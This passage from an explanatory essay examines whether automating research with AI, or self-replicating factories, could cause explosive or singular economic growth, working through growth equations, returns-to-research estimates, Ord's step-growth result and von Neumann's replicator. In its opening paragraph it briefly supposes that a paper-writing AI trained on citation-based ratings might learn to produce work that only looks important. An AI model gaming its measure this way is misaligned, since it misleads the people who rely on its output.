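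Karnofsky sketches how ordinary machine learning might automate research. Different systems could learn to write papers, design experiments or criticise manufacturing plans, and "manager" systems could divide the work among them. One difficulty is telling a program whether its research is any good. Karnofsky suggests training one model to rate papers by how later papers cite them, then using its ratings to train a second model that rates a paper from its contents alone. The second model could help to train a system that writes papers. But citations are a slow and imperfect measure of scientific value, so the writing system might learn to produce work that only looks important.

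Karnofsky's conclusion does not depend on self-improvement. Once the systems are as good as people at making more such systems, new ideas make them cheaper to produce, and the larger number of systems has more ideas. Karnofsky thinks this loop could cause explosive progress even if no system ever became more intelligent. The loop consists mostly of copying, while the surrounding technology improves. He separately suggests that PASTA might edit its own mind to become more effective, which would add an intelligence explosion.

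The generality condition is harder to drop. "All the human activities needed" covers a great deal, including building apparatus, noticing odd results and deciding which problem is worth a decade of work. Karnofsky imagines systems that acquire "generic human abilities", such as learning a subject from a textbook. A system with those abilities would come close to AGI on the learning definition. A collection of narrower systems might avoid that, but only if its designers had foreseen every kind of work science would need.

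In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers full automation the weakest point in his case. He accepts that automating 99% of the work might have far less effect than automating all of it. AI systems might be able to design experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's approval. A task that takes 1% of the effort may also take most of the time, such as waiting five years to see whether a drug causes cancer.

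Karnofsky replies that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These could then supply the energy and materials to build more of them. This avoids regulators and clinical trials, but it requires machines that can together reproduce an industrial base. Karnofsky acknowledges that he hasn't shown in detail how any of this would escape the bottlenecks.

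### Chips that help to design chips

Some writers argue that people and their tools already form a self-improving intelligence. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a 2012 reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world, so an isolated program could not become superintelligent by thinking alone. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he called the "global brain". His argument is a good reason to doubt that a program with no data and no means of running experiments could become superintelligent. It is weaker against an AI with laboratories, robots and internet access.

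In 2010, the software engineer Ramez Naam described the chipmaker Intel, with its people and machines taken together, as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain earlier chips. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations and let the design software do more of the work, which helps the engineers design the next generation. Magnus Vinding quotes Naam at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book first published in 2016.

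Neither Naam nor Vinding offers this as a route to a singularity. Naam argues that the loop has existed for decades without causing runaway growth. Percentage growth at Intel and Google slowed as the companies got bigger, because other forces held it back. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible then depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

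Naam's evidence is weaker than it looks because he measures growth by things like revenue and staff, and a company can run out of customers while its designs continue to improve. Transistor counts, which are closer to what the loop produces, kept doubling for decades. But the doubling didn't speed up, so Intel still isn't an example of a runaway. It does show that improvement can be spread across people and tools, and that such a loop can continue for a long time at an ordinary pace.

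Yudkowsky again attributes the ordinary pace to the unchanging human brain. A faster chip lets an engineer run a better simulation, but the engineer still has to understand the result and decide what to try. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson raised the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted his team to build software tools and use them to build better ones. Engelbart's tools changed computing, but his team did not race ahead of the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky gave the same explanation for this.

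This reply to Naam is strong but limited. It doesn't count against Drexler's services, which would take over the engineers' tasks. And Vinding doubts that engineers are the main limit on progress. If factories and power stations are, replacing the engineers would speed up the loop only until it reached that limit. Automating chip design should make chips improve much faster if Yudkowsky's explanation is right, but if Vinding's is right, it should mostly leave more designs waiting to be manufactured.

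### Accelerations before computers

Human minds may have fixed ability, but their number can grow. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of long-run history on this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people will then produce ideas twice as fast. Suppose also that before modern times better technology mainly fed more people, so population rose in step with technology. The growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size:

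Growth rate of population = constant × population

Each time the population in the model doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. This singular growth comes entirely from people reproducing and sharing ideas, without anyone becoming more intelligent.

Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population for most of history. He also used a natural experiment in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several groups of people, who then had little or no contact for thousands of years. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. This order fits the theory, but these are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and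 in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson describes the same history as a series of jumps. He puts the doubling time of the human population at about 250,000 years in the hunting era and about 900 years in the farming era, and that of the world economy at about 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth was roughly steady within each era, and each new way of living made it 60 to 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, or that there will be one.

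Ancient population estimates may not be accurate enough to tell jumps in growth from a smooth acceleration. Published estimates of world population range from about 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC, and from about 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. These ranges imply an average doubling time of anywhere from about 1,150 to 2,450 years over that period. The estimates for dates in between, which would show whether growth rose gradually or suddenly, are no better. It is much safer to say that growth was far faster after 1800 than in the Stone Age, and that no intelligent machine caused the change.

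These accelerations show that growth can speed up enormously without any improvement in intelligence, but not that it can outrun human understanding. A farmer in 3000 BC would hardly have noticed the world's population growing in a lifetime. Kremer's loop also weakened once people became richer and started having fewer children, and since the 1960s the population has grown more slowly even though it is larger. People can't multiply fast enough anyway. Even at 4% a year, about the highest rate that births have sustained in any country, a population takes 18 years to double.

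For the loop to go much faster, something that reproduces more quickly than people would have to do the inventing. Hanson suggests a machine that can replace most human labour, and he thinks the most likely way to get one is to copy a human brain into a computer. Factories could then produce new workers much faster than people can raise children. Each copy would have the general intelligence of the original person, but the copies could speed up growth without being more intelligent than that person.

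## What growth models require for a singularity

The same growth equation can describe both Hanson's multiplying workers and Good's ever more intelligent machines. The equation contains a quantity that grows and a number for how strongly the growth feeds back on itself, but no term for general intelligence. Assumptions about what machines can do enter the model only when a modeller decides what the growing quantity represents and who does the work.

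### One equation and its date

Let A be whatever is growing, such as the number of machines, the efficiency of a program or some measure of ability. The standard model is

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and r sets the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A grows. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A passes every finite level before a fixed date.

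To find the date, take the time that each small rise in A needs, which is the size of the rise divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = A₀^(1−r) ÷ (k × (r − 1))

The initial growth rate, g, is the initial speed divided by the initial size, or k × A₀^(r−1). Substituting this leaves

t* = 1 ÷ ((r − 1) × g)

So the date depends only on g and r. If g is 1 a year, fast enough to double A in about eight months, the asymptote is ten years away when r is 1.1 and one year away when r is 2. An economy that starts out growing at 3% a year, with r equal to 2, reaches the asymptote in 33 years. Kremer's population equation has r equal to 2, and so does Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.

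The table shows how long A takes to reach various sizes when g is 1 a year.

| Exponent r | Years to grow 10-fold | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow 1,000,000-fold | Years to the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.0 | 29.8 | none |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Whether r is just above or just below 1 determines whether there is an asymptote, but it has much less effect on when A reaches a large finite size. A thousandfold rise takes ten years at r = 0.9 and five at r = 1.1. For the singularity in the loose sense of change too fast to follow, the middle columns probably matter more than the last one. The bottom row is different because so much of the growth comes at the end. A grows only tenfold in the first 0.9 years, then another hundredfold in about five weeks.

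### Counting copies of a researcher

To apply the equation to AI research, economists usually start from a model of how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond. Because the exponent on A is below 1, growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed.

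AI can change this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology. Suppose an AI system does research as well as a person. Let A be its computational efficiency and C the computing power available to it. The number of researchers is then the number of copies that can run, L = C × A. Putting this into the research model gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is greater than 1 exactly when λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research, or how many times technology doubles when research effort doubles once. In the research model, steady growth requires L^λ to rise in proportion to A^β, so each doubling of L comes with λ/β doublings of A. If the ratio is above 1, doubling the workforce more than doubles the efficiency, which more than doubles the workforce again.

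This is the labour explosion that Ord distinguishes from an intelligence explosion. A system that starts at the level of a human researcher is still at that level when the equation reaches infinity. Ord treats the model as a sort of lower bound, because the copies could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would.

This model still requires general intelligence in the research sense, but not in the other two senses. The step L = C × A assumes that a copy can completely replace a human researcher. If copies could write code but not choose experiments, L would depend partly on the number of people, which doesn't grow when the code becomes more efficient.

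The returns to research, λ/β, determine whether growth is singular, but not how soon it reaches the asymptote. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and r is 1.1, so with g at 1 a year the asymptote is ten years away. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, the ratio is the same, but r is 1.01 and the asymptote is a hundred years away. The best-known estimates of research productivity, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cannot distinguish these cases because they measure only the ratio.

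### Estimates of the returns

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews estimates of the returns to research. Bloom and colleagues put the returns at about one third for the whole economy. Another study raises this to three fifths by allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. AI research might avoid that fall, since a company can run any number of copies of its best model.

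For semiconductors, the returns to research are about 5. Thorstad's numbers for Moore's law imply a similar figure. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts rose three-million-fold, or between 21 and 22 doublings. That is roughly five doublings of transistor count for each doubling of effort. He used this history to show, correctly, that ideas get harder to find, but it also puts the returns well above the threshold of 1.

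The returns to software research are harder to estimate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence from language models, computer vision and other fields in 2025. They estimated that software efficiency had roughly doubled each year, so that a given capability needed half as much computing power, while the number of AI researchers had grown slightly more slowly. This implies returns above 1. After various adjustments, Forethought gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end of that range, a software-only feedback loop would slow down.

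All these figures are calculated as if researchers' work produced the whole improvement. But chip designers also benefited from discoveries in other industries, and AI researchers had far more computing power for their experiments each year. If part of the gain came from those inputs, more thinking alone would yield less than the figures suggest. Trammell and Korinek add that useful research may need information that only economic activity generates, in which case a huge population of "virtual Einsteins" would eventually run short of it. However, λ could be higher for machines than for people, because people can only share ideas slowly, by talking and writing, while a large, closely connected AI system might lose less to duplicated work.

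### When copying becomes singular

A factory that builds factories of a fixed design doesn't need research. Twice as many factories build twice as many new ones, so r is 1 and growth is exponential. If each factory becomes 10% more productive every time the total doubles, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of factories raised to the power 0.14, because 2 to the power 0.14 is about 1.1. That makes r about 1.14, so in the model, the number of factories becomes infinite in a finite time.

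If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eleven months, and the whole infinite series takes 11 years. Growth would look ordinary at first, with about six doublings after five years instead of the five that a fixed design would give. After ten years there would have been about 25 instead of ten.

Something has to supply those improvements faster and faster. Human engineers could probably keep up at first. But eleven weeks before the end of the series, each doubling takes only a week, so they would have to find another 10% improvement every week, and soon after that every day. If they instead improved the design by 10% a year regardless of the number of factories, that number would grow as a double exponential, which is faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Such growth belongs to Ord's neglected class between exponential and singular growth.

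Factories could improve somewhat through experience, without any artificial researcher, because running more of them gives more chances to notice what works. This probably couldn't continue for long without new designs. Machines would then have to do the engineering, and the number or speed of these machine engineers would have to rise along with the number of factories. Copying can therefore give singular growth only when combined with improvement. The system that supplies the improvement doesn't have to be generally intelligent, as long as it can keep finding better factory designs.

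### Automating production or automating research

Trammell and Korinek compare these two kinds of automation for a whole economy. In production, they start with machines that can fully replace workers, so that output is

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their respective productivities. If the machines build more machines, A is the number one machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, output grows exponentially at a rate set by how fast the machines build more machines. Today, the rate depends on how quickly technology makes each worker more productive, which has been about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If A rises, growth is super-exponential. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

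Limited natural resources could prevent this acceleration but still allow very fast growth. In one version of the model, land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income and technology improves at a constant rate. The economy then settles into exponential growth at 20 times the rate of technological improvement, compared with about 1.5 times when only capital accumulates and it receives a third of income. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation would raise annual growth from about 1.5% to 20%.

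Automating research alone has less certain effects, because human workers must still use the new technology to produce things. With economy-wide returns of one third and a constant population, even exponential growth would fade. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

A burst of progress could come before that. Trammell and Korinek use a published estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to develop machines that automate production.

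Returns above 1 would make automating research more explosive than automating production, but other models limit how much growth it can produce. If many experiments must be done one after another, adding researchers raises growth only up to some maximum. The need for profit could also keep research below its fastest possible pace, because a firm has little reason to pay for an invention that a better one will replace within weeks.

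Automating production is therefore the more dependable way to change the growth rate, while automating research has a wider range of possible outcomes. Doing both is more powerful than either. In one version of their model, research is fully automated and capital can partly replace labour in production. Growth there is singular if

λ/β > 1 − α

where α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. More output pays for more machines, which do more research, so the research loop doesn't have to be self-sustaining. With returns of only one third, α would have to exceed two thirds. It is about one third today, and it rises as machines take over more of the work in production. Weak returns to research are no obstacle to singular growth if enough of the rest of the economy runs on machines.

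### How much work has to be automated

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to an economy with several research sectors. Better chips help software research, better software helps chip research, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

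The five per cent scenario also assumes that AI has already replaced every software researcher. The result depends, too, on how the model combines tasks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that the model multiplies the outputs of different tasks together, an assumption known as Cobb-Douglas. An abundance of one task can then make up for a shortage of another. On this assumption, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, and 8% is enough to double the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect on whether growth explodes as automating one in the production of final goods.

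They call the six-year figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach its asymptote, as the first equation would suggest when r is close to 1.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) centres its model on bottlenecks. It models tasks as "weak links", meaning that an unlimited amount of one task cannot make up for too little of another. A restaurant with infinitely fast cooks still can't serve more meals than its waiters can carry. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and well below 1 in this model.

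Suppose machines do 13% of equally important tasks and become a million times more productive at them, while everything else stays the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, total output rises about sixfold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises by only about 15%, even if the machines become infinitely productive.

Jones and Tonetti base their model on American data and estimate that if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improved quickly at the tasks they already did, but most of the benefit came from giving them more tasks. In their simulations, automation also produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, income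 becomes infinite around 2060, after the last weak links have been automated.

These numbers are tentative because the paper is a preliminary draft and the economists used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks were automated in which years, a step they call "heroic". The more important result is that strong bottlenecks delay singular growth in their model but don't rule it out.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model in an earlier draft left out what AI researchers most expect. The model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity everywhere, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment, and no way to direct research at the tasks that hold production back. These are good reasons not to treat the model's slow forecast as a test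 of recursive self-improvement. But faster AI self-improvement would remove bottlenecks in the rest of the economy only if the improved systems could also take over the tasks that cause them.

Research can have weak links too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a calculation that computers do almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still be explosive if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Nobody has yet shown that AI will do so.

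The elasticity of substitution therefore strongly affects how general the machines must be. If tasks easily substitute for one another, systems that do a small fraction of them could be enough for growth to explode. If tasks are weak links, machines have to cover nearly all of them first. A large collection of narrow systems could still provide that coverage, as in Drexler's account, but a small set of narrow skills would not be enough.

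### Three loops with different delays

Forethought divides the feedback into software, chip-technology and chip-production loops, and shows that stronger feedback can be slower. In the software loop, AI systems do the work of AI researchers. In the chip-technology loop, they also design better chips and chipmaking equipment. In the chip-production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the materials. The probabilities below are for progress accelerating after full automation. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe them as very rough.

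| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Chance when combined with the loops above it | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

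"Accelerating" here means that each step in capability takes less time than the one before. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower. The gains are in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as though they were additional chips. They are based on estimates of physical limits, which give little indication of how much of that range anyone could reach.

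The chip-production loop is the slowest, but Forethought considers it the most likely to keep accelerating. Doubling the number of robots can double the number they build, which gives r equal to 1 if materials remain available. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce materials could lower r again, although past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. Software research has no similar guarantee, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double the number of ideas they find.

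A failed software explosion would therefore not rule out a singularity. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand before progress slows, and a slower explosion begins later, when machines take over chip design and manufacturing. In another, the software loop never accelerates, but the full industrial loop starts at roughly the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. Both scenarios would require far more physical automation than Good's argument mentions.

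The delays are also a good reason to doubt the fastest take-offs. Forethought calls Bostrom's take-off within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a new model takes about three months and computing power is limited. AI might shorten the training time, but only after some rounds of training at roughly the present speed.

### Why the time per round has to approach zero

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system began contributing to research as soon as someone had the idea for it. Real systems improve in steps. A laboratory has to find a better method, train a model with it and put the model to work before the improvement can help find the next one. Ord's main result shows what happens when a model includes the time each step takes.

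When r is 2, each round adds the square of A's current value. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five rounds. If each round takes three months, A reaches the last figure after 15 months, while the continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity after three months. With a fixed time per round, however, A never has a vertical asymptote, because only a finite number of rounds come before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

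Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- A would pass every finite level if the rounds continued forever. The gains may get smaller, but their sum must have no upper limit.

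Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a year. Their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite. There is then a singularity even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to A, because A still grows without limit.

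In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example using the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky did in 1996. If AIs do the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, speed reaches an asymptote after 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double each time. If the machines in round n of improvement are n² times as fast as the first, the total time is about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total time has no limit and there is no asymptote.

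Eth and Davidson considered a similar possibility for AI training. If each new system made its successor slightly faster to train and run, and this continued indefinitely, the rounds would eventually become short enough for singular growth. They do not suggest that the improvements could actually continue indefinitely.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but he expects this to stop yielding improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chipmaking equipment could take decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has some minimum.

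Growth can still be fast if doubling times have a minimum. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a week, the first seven would take almost four years, and speed would then double every week. This is only exponential growth, but it would multiply speed by about 4.5 quadrillion a year until some resource runs out. Ord expects a milder version of this pattern, in which growth accelerates while machines take over the research, continues at a faster exponential rate, and finally levels off.

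His result weakens every prediction of a literal singularity, including the six-year one, but does little to weaken predictions of dangerously rapid change. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of AI progress every year.

Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on how the loop behaves as ability keeps rising. For example, if an AI system's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would not produce a singularity. Returns measured at slightly above or below 1 are therefore weak evidence either way. Ord suggests that governments could ask the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, since that could reveal an acceleration even when measures of intelligence are unreliable.

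### When the wrong quantity reaches infinity

Chalmers worried that an argument for an intelligence explosion might succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Ord shows that singular growth partly avoids this problem. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, but if a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too.

Whether growth reaches a singularity can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a program makes an error once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and finally never, its average number of tasks between errors goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity. Its success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 100%, which is still finite. A narrow system could therefore reach a singularity on the first measure by becoming perfect at its job.

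Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizons published by the evaluation organisation METR, which measure AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long the task. It might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or fail to remember what it had learned.

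The efficiency in the labour-explosion model has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. With unlimited computing power, a system might solve every such problem and still be poor at work whose results nobody can reliably score. If AI research includes enough of that work, the loop would stall before efficiency went to infinity. Otherwise, efficiency could go to infinity and the system could still be less capable than people in fields where results are hard to score.

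## How self-replicating machines work and how fast they could multiply

In the growth models, a factory that makes factories multiplies exponentially even if nobody improves it. Such a factory has to make all of its own parts, including whatever controls it. Von Neumann worked out the logic in the 1940s, and a NASA study produced a rough factory design in 1980. More recently, researchers have treated a whole economy as the machine and estimated how fast it could copy itself once it no longer needed human workers.

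### A description with two uses

A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem in his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois by using one description in two ways. Arthur Burks edited the lectures and published them in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

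The machine floats in a container with an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that join or cut other parts, and simple logic elements. The machine has three units and a description:

- The constructor, A, follows a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
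- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The description is a chain of girders that encodes the steps for building A, B and C as a row of zeros and ones. It does not describe itself.

To reproduce the machine, C first starts B, which copies the description. C then starts A, which follows one copy as instructions to build a new A, B and C. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and separates it from the parent. The offspring then has everything the parent had. The description doesn't need to contain a description of itself, and so on endlessly, because B copies it like any other chain of girders.

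How fast the machines multiply depends on how many copies of the description B makes. In von Neumann's version, B uses up the original description and makes two copies. A uses up one copy and the offspring takes the other, which leaves the parent with no description, so only one machine at a time can ever reproduce. Burks pointed out that if B makes three copies, the parent can keep one. The number of machines able to reproduce then doubles every round.

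Random damage to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing. A change in the description affects the offspring, which is built from it. If the change is in the instructions for A, B or C, the offspring is usually sterile. Von Neumann therefore added a fourth unit, D, which has no role in reproduction and could do anything else. Offspring built with changed instructions for D alone can still reproduce, and their descendants inherit the change. He suggested making this kind of inheritance part of the definition of self-reproduction, so that a growing crystal would not qualify.

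Von Neumann also wanted to explain how living things could have had descendants far more complicated than themselves, even though a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. He concluded that there must be a threshold of complexity below which machines can make only simpler machines. Machines above it can make others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had neither a good estimate nor an exact definition of complexity.

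Von Neumann's design shows how a machine can make something more complex than itself. If A, B and C receive a description of A, B, C and D, they build a machine with one more unit than they have. But something has to add D to the description, and the machine cannot tell whether D is an improvement. Mutation makes such changes in living things and natural selection keeps the useful ones, while in Good's argument an intelligent machine does both. Crossing von Neumann's threshold makes improvement possible but does not provide a source of changes or a way to judge them.

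### A program that prints itself

The same method works in two lines of the programming language Python. This program prints an exact copy of itself:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name s. The second prints that text with a quoted copy of it inserted at the marker %r. The symbol \n starts a new line, and %% prints as a single %. The program therefore uses the text twice, as instructions for laying out the output and as data to copy.

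Small changes to the program have the effects von Neumann described. If someone misspells "print" inside the quoted text, the program still runs, but the copy it prints has the misspelling in its second line and crashes, so the offspring is sterile. A harmless comment added at the end of the quoted text appears in every later generation, but one added at the end of the second line is missing from the first copy because the quoted text doesn't include it.

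Self-copying takes no intelligence. Freitas and Zachary (1981) noted that people had already written self-copying programs in many languages. But a self-copying Python program, for example, relies on a computer and a Python interpreter that somebody else built. A physical replicator has to make the equivalent of these or find them in its surroundings.

### NASA's lunar factory

Von Neumann's machine is supplied with its parts. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara sketched a lunar factory that would make its own. Freitas and Gilbreath published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). A "seed" of 100 tons, about as much as four Apollo missions could land, would unpack itself over a year. Robots would melt lunar soil into a paved floor, put up a roof of solar cells and dig more soil. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful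 elements, other machines would turn these into parts, and assembly robots would build new machines. The finished factory would be 120 metres across, use 1.7 megawatts and make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as working assumptions, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures, rather than deriving them from a detailed design. It checked that a rough list of equipment was consistent with them. The equipment on the list totaled between 63 and 146 tons and needed between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The computer needed 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) of memory, which is less than an ordinary phone holds today, though the software would be far harder to write than to store.

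The main engineering problem is closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicator can supply without outside help. Earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate had found that they could make 90% to 96% of what they needed. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which were light but hard-to-make items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The lunar team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still provide some of the control, according to Freitas and Merkle's (2004) survey of replicator designs, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The seed even included a seven-ton plant for making chips.

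The team tried to reach complete closure by avoiding rare elements. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 tons of lunar soil for every ton of new factory, while a design with only 18 elements would need 45 tons. Either design could reach 90% closure with no more than about 14 tons.

Parts raise a similar problem, because the machines that make parts have parts of their own, which must be added to the list of parts to make. If each kind of part on the list adds, on average, half a new kind, the list ends up twice as long as it started. If each adds 0.9, it ends up ten times as long, and if each adds one or more, it never ends. The list can end, since industry on Earth makes all its own machines, but that industry relies on millions of people. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was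 unknown.

### What doubling does, and what one missing part does

If the first lunar factory takes a year to set up and every factory then copies itself once a year, there are two factories after two years, four after three and 512 after ten. Even a small gap in closure can stop the doubling. If each new factory needs four tons of vitamin parts and rockets deliver 100 tons a year, the deliveries supply only 25 new factories a year.

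| Years since landing | Factories with complete closure | Factories with 100 tons of imports a year | Factories if imports stop after year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 64 | 57 | 32 |
| 10 | 512 | 132 | 32 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 382 | 32 |

The imports are only 4% of each factory's mass, but from the seventh year they limit the whole system to linear growth of 25 factories a year. Growth stops if the rocket deliveries stop. Improving closure from 96% to 99% would raise the limit to 100 factories a year, but would delay the change to linear growth by only two years.

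The years in the table are working years. In the NASA study, each one takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in darkness half the time. The study also claims that output could reach about a million tons a year within ten years. That figure depends on a faster scheme in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so ten factories would finish the next one in a tenth of a year. The number of factories would still grow exponentially, but by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of two, reaching 12,367 after ten working years. The scheme assumes that thousands of factories could share a single construction job without getting in each other's way, which seems very optimistic.

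The factories would also run out of space. Fewer than 32 doublings would produce about three billion factories, enough to cover the Moon. Long before then, factories in the middle would have no free ground next to them. If only those at the edge could expand, the covered area would grow with the square of time instead of exponentially. Moving materials and machines outwards could postpone this, but the distances would keep increasing.

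### What anyone has built

Freitas and Merkle's survey includes designs that are far less independent than the lunar factory. They differ in what they take in, whether they can move, whether their instructions can change and where control comes from. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines store no plans and follow signals from outside, so turning off the transmitter stops them. At the other extreme is a microscopic replicator that lives free in nature. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of five things it would have to combine: movement, a protective shell, a complete set of instructions with a computer to follow them, the ability to break down whatever chemicals it finds, and the ability to build with the results.

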